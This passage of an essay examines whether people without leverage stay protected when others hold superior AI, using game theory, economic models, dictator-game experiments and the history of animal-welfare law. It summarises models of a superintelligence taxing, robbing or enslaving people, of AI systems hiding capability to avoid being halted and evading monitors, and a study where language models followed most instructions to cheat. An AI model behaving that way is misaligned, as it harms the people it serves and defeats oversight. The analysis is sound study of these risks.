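- An active recipient accepts offers from innocent providers and rejects every offer from a guilty one, however generous.

A provider who gives nothing to a helpless person keeps the whole good that day. But he will get nothing when he is a recipient himself, and active recipients will destroy what he produces, so he shares if he cares enough about the future.

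Sugden restates the idea with a simpler game, based on the collections that some British workers held for sick colleagues before the welfare state. Suppose ten workers share a scheme with two people who fall ill as often as anyone else but can never contribute. One of the twelve falls ill each week, and each healthy worker gives that person a coin, which is worth twice as much to someone who is ill. Over an average twelve weeks, each worker does as follows:

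| Rule | Pays | Receives when ill | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Workers help only one another | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Workers help everyone | 11 | 18 | 7 |

Suppose everyone follows the rule of helping everyone, and one worker refuses to give to a person who can never contribute. He saves one coin but loses his good standing until he next contributes. He has a one-in-twelve chance of falling ill the following week and losing help worth 18 coins, an average loss of 1.5 coins. Refusing therefore loses him more than it saves, as long as the scheme is likely to continue.

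The table illustrates Eriksson's objection to Vanderschraaf. The workers do better by helping everyone than by having no scheme, but better still by helping only one another. Self-interested workers therefore have no reason to choose the generous rule if they can tell who will never contribute, which she thinks is usually easy. The punishments don't explain their choice, because with the right punishments self-interested people would follow almost any rule. Vanderschraaf calculated that even someone who always had to share with inactive people would gain from the generous rule if he was inactive himself more than about 29% of the time. That explains why people who sometimes need help would support one another, but not why they would include someone who always needs it.

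Sugden similarly denies that the workers' relationship with the two others is mutually advantageous. He thinks the workers might include the other two out of humanity, or because people tend to stretch a familiar rule, and that self-interest would then help to sustain the generous rule. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, distinguishes three claims about mutual advantage: that it *cannot* protect vulnerable people, that it doesn't guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them. Vanderschraaf's game refutes the first claim but not the other two.

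This kind of protection works only if the person who mistreats someone needs other people's cooperation. Those people must also find out what he did, regard his victim as innocent, and refuse to deal with him even when his offers are good. The automated household doesn't need their cooperation. If it joined the workers' scheme, it would contribute every week and never get anything it wanted. The game is more useful when two dozen people share control of the machines, since a member who robbed a neighbour might lose the cooperation of the rest, provided they regarded robbing neighbours as an offence.

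### A superintelligence that wants zinc

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies economists' theories of rulers and bandits to an AI system that is far more capable than people and gives no weight to their welfare. The AI wants people's zinc, which it can buy or steal. Thompson then removes people's defences one at a time.

At first, people can punish the AI for theft, for example by cutting its electricity. They will do so only if this leaves them better off than putting up with the theft. If the AI expects to be punished, it buys the zinc instead of stealing it.

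Next, suppose the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, and people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. If the AI steals everything, it gains 5 this year but only 1 a year once people have moved. If it takes a moderate amount, it gains 3 every year. It will take the moderate amount if its discount factor is at least 0.5, the same threshold as in the trading example. But here people lose zinc every year and get nothing in return.

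For the case where the AI has no rivals, Thompson uses the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' prosperity. Suppose a ruler takes 40% of every harvest. A bridge that adds 100 sacks to the harvest brings him 40, so he will build it if it costs him fewer than 40 sacks. He will also avoid taxing people so heavily that they stop planting. A bandit who is passing through gains nothing from next year's harvest, so he takes everything. Thompson argues that such an AI would tax people rather than plunder them if it was patient, and he expects it to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

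Finally, he considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on. The AI then has almost nothing to steal, so it has to pay in advance if it wants more. Thompson takes this argument from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

He concludes that people face the worst outcome, losing everything, only if they cannot punish the AI, they cannot escape to a rival, and the AI does not care about the future. People could still fare badly without losing everything. He acknowledges that a patient AI might enslave people, and would then feed and educate them only as far as this increased what it could extract. The argument about paying in advance also assumes that the AI cannot force people to work.

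### Human rulers whose subjects produce nothing they want

Most of this reasoning also applies to people who command AI, since economists developed it for human rulers. Such a person will die, so he may be less patient than Thompson's AI unless he cares about his heirs. Others also have more ways to punish him, because he has a body and friends. And he may want admiration or company from people even if he doesn't want goods from them, such as zinc.

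The more serious problem is that all of Thompson's protections except punishment require people's work to be worth something to the strong. A rival won't compete for people it has no use for, and a buyer won't pay in advance for zinc it doesn't want. Thompson thinks human work would keep some value because of comparative advantage. An AI that was better at everything might still leave mining to people so it could work on harder problems, such as interstellar engineering.

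But people also occupy land and use energy that machines might use more productively. Suppose the automated household can collect 3 sacks a year in tax if its neighbour farms the meadow, or grow 5 sacks a year there with its own machines. It then gains 2 sacks a year by taking the meadow, starting this year. The household still has an encompassing interest in the land, but that interest no longer gives it a reason to keep the neighbour there. Its patience no longer protects her either, because a patient household values the later harvests more and so has even more reason to evict her.

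Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them as a side effect, for example by polluting, and that they might pay it to stop. He argues that the greater the harm, the more incentive they would have to find a way to pay. That may be true, but they couldn't pay an AI that wants nothing they have. Nor could they pay a person whose machines supply everything he wants.

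### What happens as dependence ends

Mohseni models an AI that gradually stops needing people. The model divides a fixed stock of resources between people and the AI, and the result depends mainly on these quantities:

- Independence: the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human help.
- Capability: how much the AI produces from each unit of resources.
- Alignment: the weight it gives to human welfare, from 0 (none) to 1 (it cares about nothing else).
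- Bargaining power: how far the terms favour the AI, apart from each side's fallback.
- Costs of conflict: how much each side would lose if bargaining failed.

The question is whether people end up better off than they were before AI. They don't need all the resources for that, because AI also makes resources more productive in human hands. In one of Mohseni's examples, AI triples this productivity, so people would be as well off as before with a third of the resources.

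If the AI doesn't care about people, it will give up resources for their help only up to what that help adds. If it could produce 60% of its full output alone, it would give up at most 40% of the resources. That is more than the third people need to be as well off as before AI, so both sides could gain from a deal. If it could produce 70% alone, it would give up at most 30%, and no deal could leave people better off than before AI. These limits don't depend on how capable the AI is, so one a thousand times as capable would still give up as much as 40% if it needed people for 40% of its output.

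People can also protect themselves by threatening damage. If the AI does not need them, they keep their old standard of living only if they could destroy a larger share of its output than that standard requires. But the same amount of damage becomes a smaller share as the AI produces more. An AI that pays people only to avoid damage would also be better off if they did not exist.

Even when a deal could benefit people, bargaining may not produce it. An AI with overwhelming bargaining power would pay people just enough to keep them working, or their fallback if that is higher, and both may be less than they had before AI. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values for the quantities in the model. A deal that left both sides better off was possible in 62% of them, but an AI with no concern for people actually agreed to one in only 37%. (These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so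 they are not probabilities.)

### How much the strong would have to care

Once the AI neither needs nor fears people, they can stay as well off as they were before AI only if it cares about them. Mohseni proves that its alignment must be at least κx/(κx + b), where κ is its capability, x is the share of resources people need and b is their welfare before AI. In Mohseni's example, x is a third and b is 0.63, so the minimum alignment is 0.35 when capability is 1, 0.84 when it is 10, and 0.98 when it is 100. The minimum rises because a more capable AI could do more with each unit of resources it leaves to people.

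Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the strong party is whoever controls it, and "alignment" means how much those people care about everyone else, which is close to what Hume called humanity. The formula then implies that gentle usage would require more and more humanity from the strong as their machines improved. The exact numbers mean little because they depend on the units used to compare the two sides' payoffs. The rise in required humanity towards 1 also depends on the strong having insatiable goals. A man who only wants a comfortable life would soon have more than he could use, so modest concern for his neighbours might be enough to protect them, whereas a man who wants to settle other planets might never feel he had enough.

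Generous holders might also lose out to selfish ones. In another part of the model, AI systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep, so a system that leaves 10% to people spreads more slowly than one that leaves nothing. Selfish systems take over unless they can expect to lose at least 10% in penalties. If monitors catch only half of them, the penalty for each one caught has to be at least 20%. Human holders don't copy themselves, but if they were competing for land and energy, the generous ones might gradually lose influence too.

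The transition also creates a problem of trust. A party that is getting stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, so the weaker party may stop its rise before it is too late, even if both would do better under a promise they could rely on. The hundred households might block their neighbour from buying the machines, though the machines could have made everyone richer. The neighbour could reassure them by accepting binding limits before buying the machines, but would also have a reason to hide how good the machines were, even if it meant no harm. Mohseni proves a similar result for AI systems that expect people to halt any system they know to be highly capable.

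### Who keeps their leverage

The strong party's dependence on weaker people protects them only if they are hard to replace. If an AI can buy the same input from several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal, however much the AI needs the input. Someone with superior AI who relies on human farmers may pay them very little if there are many farmers and they can't organise.

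Mohseni computes an example in which an elite of 5% of the population controls something the AI depends on, such as the supply of computer chips. Even if the AI cares about nobody, the elite stays better off than before AI until the AI can produce about 92% of its full output alone. For everyone else to be better off than before, the AI's alignment must be at least 0.81 when it can produce 50% of its output alone, and at least 0.96 when it can produce 90%. Average welfare can therefore rise while most people become worse off.

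Much of this gap comes from the example's assumptions. In the example, the rest of the population has less bargaining power than the elite and would lose 80% of its earlier welfare in a conflict, against 20% for the elite. If its bargaining power and losses matched the elite's, it would need no alignment at all when the AI was 50% independent. The example therefore shows the effects of unequal leverage but gives little evidence that control of chips would create it. Mohseni's result about replaceable suppliers is better evidence for that, because most people's work is easier to replace than a chip factory.

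A holder of AI could therefore stop depending on some people long before others. For years after he stopped needing farmers, soldiers and clerks, he might still have to bargain with the engineers who make his chips. To benefit from his dependence on the engineers, the farmers would need an alliance with them, but the engineers might prefer to keep the gains for themselves.

### What the models take for granted

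Mohseni assumes without proof that AI depends less on people as it becomes more capable. If people keep finding new tasks that AI needs them for, the same theorems imply that exchange could continue to protect them. Thompson assumes in most of his cases that people keep producing something the AI wants. The two disagree less than their titles suggest, because Thompson describes how the strong would treat useful people, while Mohseni describes what happens as people become less useful. They also measure success differently, since Thompson asks whether people avoid losing everything and Mohseni asks whether they do better than before AI.

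The models also usually treat "humanity" or "the AI" as a single player. In Thompson's model, all the humans punish a theft together, but in practice each might wait for someone else to take the risk. Barry Weingast studied that problem in a game between a ruler and his citizens. Proposals to protect people by law also have to assume that people will keep some leverage. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, for example, want to give AI systems rights to make contracts and own property so that they will trade with people, but in Mohseni's model this works only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules.

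All of these results depend on assumptions about what the strong party wants. In the trading example, the household stops cooperating when its machines raise P to 3. But suppose cheating would give it a bad conscience as unpleasant as losing one sack every year from then on. T falls from 5 to 4 and P from 3 to 2, so the threshold falls from 1 back to 0.5, and a reasonably patient household would deal honestly with a neighbour it no longer needed. Experiments can test whether people with nothing to fear actually feel that way.

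## What people do in experiments when others cannot retaliate

Economists compare two games to study how people treat someone who cannot retaliate. In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the second accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the first player divides the money and the second has to accept whatever he leaves her. The players are usually strangers who never learn each other's names. Their choices are some evidence of how well the strong would treat the weak, but not of what the strong owe them.

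In the ultimatum game, a selfish proposer facing a selfish responder would offer almost nothing, because the responder would rather have a penny than nothing. A selfish dictator would give nothing. Most people give more than that. Across many ultimatum experiments, proposers offered about 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected about 16% of offers. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled more than a hundred dictator experiments and found that dictators gave about 28% on average, while 36% of them gave nothing.

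Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, compared the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse an offer, with the dictator game, where the recipient cannot. People gave significantly less as dictators, about 20% of the sum on average, and doubling the sum from $5 to $10 did not change this. If they had made offers only because they thought them fair, they would have given the same amount in both games. So fear of rejection explains some of the generosity in the ultimatum game, but not all of it, because dictators still gave something.

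### Dictators who can also take

In the usual dictator game, the worst a dictator can do is give nothing. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5 to share or keep, and also let some dictators take the other player's money.

| What the dictator could do | Dictators who gave something | Average result for the other player |
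|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | Gained $1.33 |
| Give up to $5, or take $1 | 35% | Gained $0.33 |
| Give up to $5, or take up to $5 | 10% | Lost $2.48 |
| The same, but both had worked for their money | 6% | Lost $1.00 |

Half of the giving disappeared when List allowed dictators to take a single dollar, even though anyone who wanted the other player to have a dollar could still give one. In the third game, the median dictator took $4.50 of the other player's $5. List suggests that the options change what people think others expect of them. If taking is possible, a person can give nothing and still feel that he has behaved decently. In 2014, Zhang and Ortmann rechecked Engel's analysis of pooled data and found that a taking option substantially reduced giving, whereas Engel had found no significant effect.

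Someone with superior AI can always take from others, so his position is closer to List's later games, which allow taking, than to the standard dictator game. He might think himself generous for leaving his neighbours their land, even if he sent them nothing.

The last row of the table is more encouraging about property. Before that game, dictators earned $10 and the other players $5 by handling mail for a charity for half an hour. About two-thirds of the dictators then neither gave nor took anything. This suggests that many people who would never share the automated household's thousand sacks of grain would still leave the neighbour's meadow alone. But 13 of the 47 dictators took money that a stranger had worked for, and a community with one overwhelmingly powerful neighbour would not want to run a risk like that.

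### Choosing not to know

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang showed in 2007 that people can also avoid generosity by staying ignorant. Their dictators chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the basic version, they knew that the other player would get $1 if they took $6 and $5 if they took $5. About three-quarters chose the equal split.

In another version, the computer hid the other player's payoffs. They were equally likely to be the same as before or to be reversed, in which case taking $6 was also better for the other player. Dictators could find out by clicking a button, which cost nothing. Nearly half didn't click, and most of those took the $6. In the pairs whose interests conflicted, fewer than half of the dictators now chose the equal split.

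A holder of superior AI could often easily stay ignorant in this way. If his machines divert a river, he need not ask who lives downstream. Closer contact increases giving. When Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators see the recipients and hear something about them, average giving rose to about half of the money.

### Victims who can destroy what the strong want

In Ronald Bosman and Frans van Winden's power-to-take game (2002), the weaker player could retaliate. Both players first earned some money. One of them, the taker, then announced what percentage of the other player's earnings he would take. Before he collected, she could destroy any amount of her earnings, including the part she would have kept.

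A selfish victim would destroy nothing as long as she could keep a little, so a taker who expected selfishness would demand nearly everything. On average, takers demanded a little under 60%. About a fifth of the victims destroyed some of their earnings, and most of those destroyed everything. Victims who reported more anger and contempt were more likely to destroy earnings. This is close to resentment in Hume's sense, and it left the stronger player with less money.

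It's hard to say how much the threat of retaliation restrained the takers in Bosman and van Winden's experiment. List's dictators faced no such threat, and on average they took only a fifth of what the other player had earned. But the comparison is rough, because List's dictators also had the option of giving, while Bosman and van Winden cast one player as a taker from the start.

Destruction also works only if the victim can destroy what the strong party wants. The owner of the meadow could burn her hay, but the household wants the land.

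### Leaving something for the next group

People who come later cannot retaliate either. Hauser, Rand and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), recruited Americans online to play in groups of five. Each group had a pool of 100 units, worth real money, from which each member could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next five people if the group took 50 units or fewer in total; otherwise, every later group got nothing. After each group, there was an 80% chance that another would follow. Restraint cost the members money and benefited only their successors.

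The researchers ran 20 games in which members decided individually. Although 68% of people took no more than their fair share of 10 units, the pools quickly ran out. Of the 18 games that reached a second group, only 4 still had a full pool, and none had one by the fourth group. In most groups, a minority emptied the pool by taking far more than their share.

In another 20 games, each member proposed an amount and everyone had to take the median proposal. Every pool survived until its game ended. Even under this rule, a selfish voter would have proposed 20 units, because only later groups gained from restraint.

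Much of the difference comes from how many restrained members each rule requires. With individual choice, one or two greedy members can ruin a pool, but under a median vote, three restrained members out of five are enough to protect it. If 68% of people show restraint and groups form at random, about 81% of groups will have at least three restrained members, but only about 15% will have five. Voting also made people more restrained, probably because they no longer had to worry that someone else would make their sacrifice pointless. With 88% proposing 10 units or fewer, about 99% of groups would have a restrained majority.

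But the vote had to bind everyone to work well. In a third version, three members followed the median of their own proposals while the other two took what they liked, and far fewer pools survived. Hauser and colleagues used the participants' choices to simulate longer games and estimated that after fifteen groups, 84% of pools would survive if the vote bound everyone, but only 1.5% if two members were free to ignore it.

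A person with superior AI is like one of those two members, because his neighbours cannot bind him by voting. But voting might help within a group that controls AI. If five people each had their own army of machines, their neighbours would be safe only if all five were decent. If a majority of the five had to approve any attack, three decent members would be enough.

### Acting through an AI

The household would probably seize the meadow by giving its machines an instruction, perhaps a vague one. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how delegating to machines affects cheating. Participants saw die rolls in private and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others had a machine do it.

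- When people reported for themselves, about 95% were honest.
- When they had to write an explicit rule for the machine, such as what to report after rolling a 2, about 75% were honest.
- When they chose example data for training the machine, about 50% were honest.
- When they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% were honest.

The dial let people profit from cheating without telling the machine to cheat. Similarly, someone could order his machines to secure more farmland without telling them to evict anyone.

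The same researchers also had people write instructions to human and AI agents in ordinary language. In the die game, people were about as likely to ask a human agent to cheat as an AI agent. In that game and a second one about taxes, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The four language models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die game and 60% in the tax game. An explicit ban on misreporting made the models much less likely to comply. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these percentages may not apply to current systems.

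Still, the contrast with the human agents is worrying, because a ruler who relies on people to carry out his orders will find that some refuse the worst ones. If he replaces them with machines, that restraint on him disappears unless the builders have made the machines refuse too.

The evidence about generosity is more mixed. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), Tontrup and Sprigman gave dictators $10 and let them involve ChatGPT, which carried out the transfer by sending the recipient a payment code. About 35% did so, even though it took much longer, and they gave significantly less than the others. People who generally cared more about others were *more* likely to involve the AI, so the difference probably wasn't just due to meaner participants choosing it. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that involving the AI let people be selfish with less guilt.

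Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis found the opposite in their first results, according to RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026). Their dictators were more generous when they chose through an AI than when they chose directly. In three other games, where each player's payoff depended on what both did, delegating reduced cooperation. Participants were more likely to delegate again if delegating had made them money. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews earlier research with similarly mixed results, including one experiment in which people bargained more fairly through agents they had programmed.

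One possible explanation is that people think more about fairness when they set a rule in advance than when they make a single payment. Terrucha and Köbis's participants instructed their agents beforehand, whereas Tontrup and Sprigman's dictators made the decision themselves and used ChatGPT only to deliver it. But people who set the dial in the die game also decided in advance, and they cheated the most. How specific the instructions have to be may therefore matter more than when people give them.

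People may also delegate to avoid feeling responsible, even if they gain no money by it. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked participants to choose whether a donation would buy a mosquito net for one child or vitamin supplements for seven. In samples representative of Germany and the United States, 27.8% of those who could delegate the choice to an AI did so, compared with 18.3% of those who could delegate it to another person. Those who delegated reported feeling less responsible, especially if they had delegated to an AI. Participants who could delegate to an AI also rated its moral abilities more highly when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical, which suggests that some were looking for an excuse.

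Other people may not accept the excuse. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants considered every division that favoured the dictator less appropriate if an AI had made it on his behalf than if a human had. But disapproval would restrain a powerful person only if he cared about it. The weak may also be treated worse if they use AI to represent them. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people were less fair and less cooperative when ChatGPT made the other player's decisions.

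### From the laboratory to real power

Participants in these experiments gave up very little. Hauser's players could earn at most an extra dollar. Other researchers had found similar behaviour in laboratory games with stakes about ten times larger, and Forsythe's dictators gave the same share of $10 as of $5. But these results are weak evidence of how people would act if the stakes were as large as a river valley. Someone who would give a stranger $2 might not give up land that his machines could use for decades.

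The encounters were also short. A participant playing the dictator makes one decision and goes home, while someone with superior AI might live beside the same powerless people for decades. He might become fond of them, or he might get used to taking from them and come to believe they deserve it.

The experimenters were usually watching, too. When Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues ran a dictator game in which even the experimenters could not tell who had given what, giving fell by about half. List adds that when a researcher hands someone money and asks whether he would like to share it, the question itself suggests that he should. Few people send cash to strangers in ordinary life. Someone with superior AI might not need to consider anyone's opinion.

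Experimenters also choose their dictators at random from students or online workers, while some of the people who command superior AI will be those who tried hardest to get it. They could be more ruthless than the average student, though some may have sought power to keep it from someone worse.

Perhaps the most important difference between the dictator game and superior AI is that the game's players are equals again as soon as they leave the laboratory. The dictator grew up among people who could hit him, shun him or take him to court, and his generosity may be a habit he learned there and kept during a ten-minute game. If so, the first person to hold superior AI would probably have the same habit, at least at first. His grandchildren, who might never have met anyone able to refuse them, would have had much less chance to learn it.

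## What the treatment of animals shows about gentle usage

The dictator in a laboratory game is among equals again once the game ends, but people have kept animals for thousands of years without having to answer to them. The treatment of animals is therefore the longest-running evidence of how well kindness alone protects those who cannot resist. Animals were Hume's first example of creatures owed gentle usage but not justice, and many countries now treat them roughly that way, with laws that forbid cruelty but mostly give animals no claim to land, liberty or life.

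### Bentham and the first laws against cruelty

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, discussed animals in a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He asked why the law gave their interests so little weight, and answered that laws "have been the work of mutual fear", which animals cannot use to their advantage as well as people can. This is close to Hume's view of where justice comes from, but Bentham thought it explained the neglect of animals without justifying it. He thought the important question was whether a creature could suffer, not whether it could reason or talk.

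Bentham accepted eating meat because he thought that animals do not dread death far in advance and that a butcher can kill them more quickly than nature would. He objected only to tormenting them. On his view, people may use animals for their own purposes as long as they do it gently.

Parliament rejected bills against bull-baiting in 1800 and 1802 and a broader bill against cruelty in 1809. In 1821 Richard Martin, an Irish member, proposed a bill to protect horses and cattle. When a colleague suggested protecting asses too, the House laughed so loudly that the reporter for *The Times* could not hear the rest of what he said. A version of Martin's bill became law in 1822.

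Parliament's *An Act to Prevent the Cruel and Improper Treatment of Cattle* allowed magistrates to fine anyone who "wantonly and cruelly" beat or ill-treated a horse, cow, sheep or similar animal. The fine was between ten shillings and five pounds and went to the king. Somebody had to complain on oath, and the prosecution had to begin within ten days. If the magistrate thought the complaint frivolous, he could make the complainant pay the accused up to twenty shillings. So the animal's protection depended on a stranger willing to take some trouble and risk a little money.

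The law mostly affected the poor, because drovers, carters and street sellers beat their animals in public. It did not restrict hunting or scientific experiments. William Windham, who led the opposition to the 1809 bill, had complained that it would harass the lower classes and leave gentlemen's sports alone. The complaint helped him defend bull-baiting and similar sports, but it was largely accurate. The legislators were restraining people weaker than themselves, which is much easier than limiting their own conduct.

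Parliament also had people in mind when it protected animals. The preamble to its *Cruelty to Animals Act* of 1835, which extended protection to more species, mentioned the "Demoralization of the People" and dangers to life and property as well as the suffering of "dumb Animals".

### The growth of industrial farming

In the twentieth century, technology allowed farmers to start keeping pigs and poultry indoors in very large numbers. Vitamin D supplements, for example, prevented the weak bones that hens developed when kept out of the sun all year.

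People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, roughly eleven for every person, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). This was 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. *Defining a Farmed Animal* cites FAO data showing that 35 billion farmed vertebrates were alive in 2024, five times as many as in 1961.

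The share of these animals living in intensive systems is harder to estimate. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) puts it at 74% for land animals worldwide. That figure comes from *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates* (Anthis and Anthis, 2019), which warns that it relies heavily on an earlier report with an unclear method. The American figure, about 99% of livestock in 2022, has a better basis in the national farm census, though it reflects how many animals a farm confines, not how much space each one has. In high-income countries, pig and poultry production is almost entirely intensive, according to *How and why animal welfare concerns evolve in developing countries*, whereas 57% of Africa's pork still comes from backyards. The global percentage could be far off, but most farmed land animals probably live in intensive systems.

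In the strictest farm confinement systems, a sow cannot turn around and a hen cannot spread her wings. Bentham's argument for eating meat does not apply to this treatment, because the animals suffer from how they live rather than how they die.

People in rich countries could afford to treat animals better than their ancestors did, and many say they want to. Farm Sanctuary's campaign page *Don't Let Factory Farms Silence Voters* reports that eight in ten American voters support bans on cruel confinement in their own states. Yet confinement spread furthest in rich countries. This fits Mohseni's result that the weak need more goodwill from the strong as the strong find more productive uses for what they could take. Better sheds and feed increased what farmers could gain from confining animals, and public sympathy did not grow enough to stop them.

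### Why profitable suffering escapes the law

American law protects animals much better from cruelty that has no economic benefit than from cruelty that lowers the price of food. In 2018 Congress banned the slaughter of dogs and cats for meat. In 2019 it made it a federal crime to crush or burn animals, or to subject them to several other kinds of extreme cruelty, but exempted customary farming practices. The main federal animal protection law, the Animal Welfare Act, does not cover animals raised for food. The Department of Agriculture does not apply the federal law on humane slaughter to poultry, which make up most of the land animals Americans kill for food.

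Most American states also exempt common or accepted farming practices from their cruelty laws. David Wolfson and Mariann Sullivan argued in "Foxes in the Hen House" (2004) that this lets the industry decide what counts as cruelty. If one farmer invents a painful way to save money, a prosecutor may be able to charge him, but once most farmers copy him, the practice becomes customary and therefore legal.

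Courts have sometimes ruled against profitable or customary farming practices. In *Ford v Wiley* (1889), English judges held that sawing off the horns of adult cattle was cruel, even though it made the animals easier to keep and more valuable. In 2008 New Jersey's Supreme Court struck down a rule that treated farming methods as humane if agricultural colleges or veterinary schools commonly taught them. So a law against cruelty can restrict profitable practices, but only if legislators and judges do not let the people who profit decide what counts as cruel.

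Intelligence does not explain the pattern, because people treat the same species differently in different roles. One rabbit may be a pet while another lives in a cage on a farm. Ignorance does not explain it either, because people realise that farm animals have feelings. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar remark that nobody really doubts that pigs are sentient, but that this does them little good.

Affection is a better explanation, though profit also seems to matter. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren held that an animal's relationships with people can raise its moral status, which would give pets a higher status than their capacities alone would. But affection and profit are hard to separate, since most people do not make money from their pets. Where they do, affection seems to protect animals less well. Breeders produce flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe, because buyers like how they look.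 Affection still seems to matter, since American shelters kill hundreds of thousands of dogs and cats a year, mostly animals that nobody has offered to take home.

How animals are treated also depends on whether outsiders can see it. The 1822 Act worked best in the street, but most farm animals now live in closed sheds. Several American states have passed laws against secretly filming on farms, though courts have struck some of them down. The industry presumably wanted these laws because it expected the public to object to what the films showed.

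All this supports Zagorac's view that the strong stop showing humanity when it conflicts with their own interests. A follower of Hume can reply that industrial farming shows only that people neglect their duties of humanity. People neglect duties of justice too, and nobody concludes that those are worthless. This is a reasonable defence of humanity as a moral duty, but when someone steals a field, the owner usually complains, and her complaint can remind everyone of the rule. Hens cannot complain when a whole industry treats them badly, and after a few decades people may regard that treatment as normal farming.

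### Cage bans and the people who won them

Some reforms have made farming more expensive. Since 2012 the European Union has banned barren battery cages for hens, though it still allows larger "enriched" ones. In 2018, 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 12, according to Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded*. The measure bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from tightly confined animals, even those raised in other states. Pork producers challenged it, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2023.

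The producers then turned to Congress. In April 2026 the House of Representatives passed a farm bill that would have cancelled California's rules for pork (Moynihan, *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*, 2026). The Senate's agriculture committee rejected a similar proposal by 11 votes to 10 (AG Information Network of the West, *Senate committee rejects Prop 12 farm bill language*, 2026). On 6 December, leaders of the two chambers' agriculture committees released an agreed text. *Major victory for farmed animals* (Humane World Action Fund, 2026) reports that the text left out the override, and counts this as the fifth failed attempt since 2008 to override such state laws. The bill was not yet law, and *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China* (Cameron, 2026) gives 11 December as the deadline for passing it.

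The European reform has been slower:

- More than 1.4 million people signed a petition against cages, and in 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a ban by 2023. It did not do so, and about 300 million animals a year still spend time in cages, according to Compassion in World Farming's *It’s time to end cages*.
- On 11 November 2026, Harvey (2026), in *EU pushes ahead with plan to ban caged hen egg farming*, reported that the EU still planned to ban cages for laying hens.
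- A leaked version of the plan would give egg producers twelve years to change, until 2040, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026). Farmers usually slaughter laying hens before they are two, so at least six more generations of hens could live in cages during the transition.
- On 25 November the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had failed in its obligation by not updating its timetable, as the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) reports.

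Voters, campaigners and judges won all of these reforms for the animals, who could have done nothing to bring them about themselves. These third parties got results because they had power over the farmers. California's voters, for instance, could close a very large market to anyone who broke their rules.

Reform can also give some powerful people a reason to keep it. Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer who campaigns for Proposition 12, told Moynihan that he gets about 5% more for the hogs he sells in California. More than 5,300 farmers and producers opposed federal attempts to override the state laws, according to Humane World Action Fund. Weak parties are probably safer if someone powerful profits from protecting them, though Maxwell would lose his premium if Californians stopped caring about pigs.

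These gains are real, but people who dislike cages protect animals with the help of a state that can fine farmers, and nobody could fine the automated household.

### From animals to powerless people

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that we should avoid "outcomes analogous to factory farming" for digital minds. They worry that people could create, imprison and mistreat such minds inside a computer, where nobody would see it. They also worry about consent, because a company could copy one unusually compliant mind into an enormous workforce that never objected. Their case concerns AI systems that might have moral status, not humans living under someone who commands AI.

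Powerless people would have several advantages over farm animals. They could organise, say what was being done to them, and contradict anyone who claimed they were content. The holders of AI would recognise them as human, and might have friends or relatives among them. Unlike farm animals, they would also start with property and other legal rights, which somebody would have to take away or ignore.

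The holders would also have less to gain from confining people than farmers do from confining pigs. The automated household doesn't need its neighbours for food, and its machines do all its work, but it wants their land. Wild animals may therefore be a better comparison than farmed ones. Few people wish wild animals harm, and many love them, but people have turned much of their habitat into fields and towns. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018) that wild mammals make up only about 4% of the world's mammals by weight, and that nearly all the rest are people and livestock. A group with superior AI could displace its neighbours in the same way without being deliberately cruel to them.

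But colonised and enslaved people had all or nearly all the human advantages, and others still treated them terribly. Bentham observed that the law had put slaves on the same footing as animals. Enslaved Americans could speak, but Southern courts would not hear their testimony against white people, and several states made it a crime to teach them to read. Even kinship often failed to protect them, since some slaveholders kept their own children as slaves or sold them.

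Existing rights could also fail to protect people. By 1830 the Cherokee had treaties with the United States, a written constitution and a newspaper in their own language. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their territory. In 1838 soldiers forced them to leave anyway, and by a common estimate about 4,000 of them died. The Cherokee could speak and organise, and they had recognised rights and the Supreme Court's support, but no one with enough force was willing to protect them.

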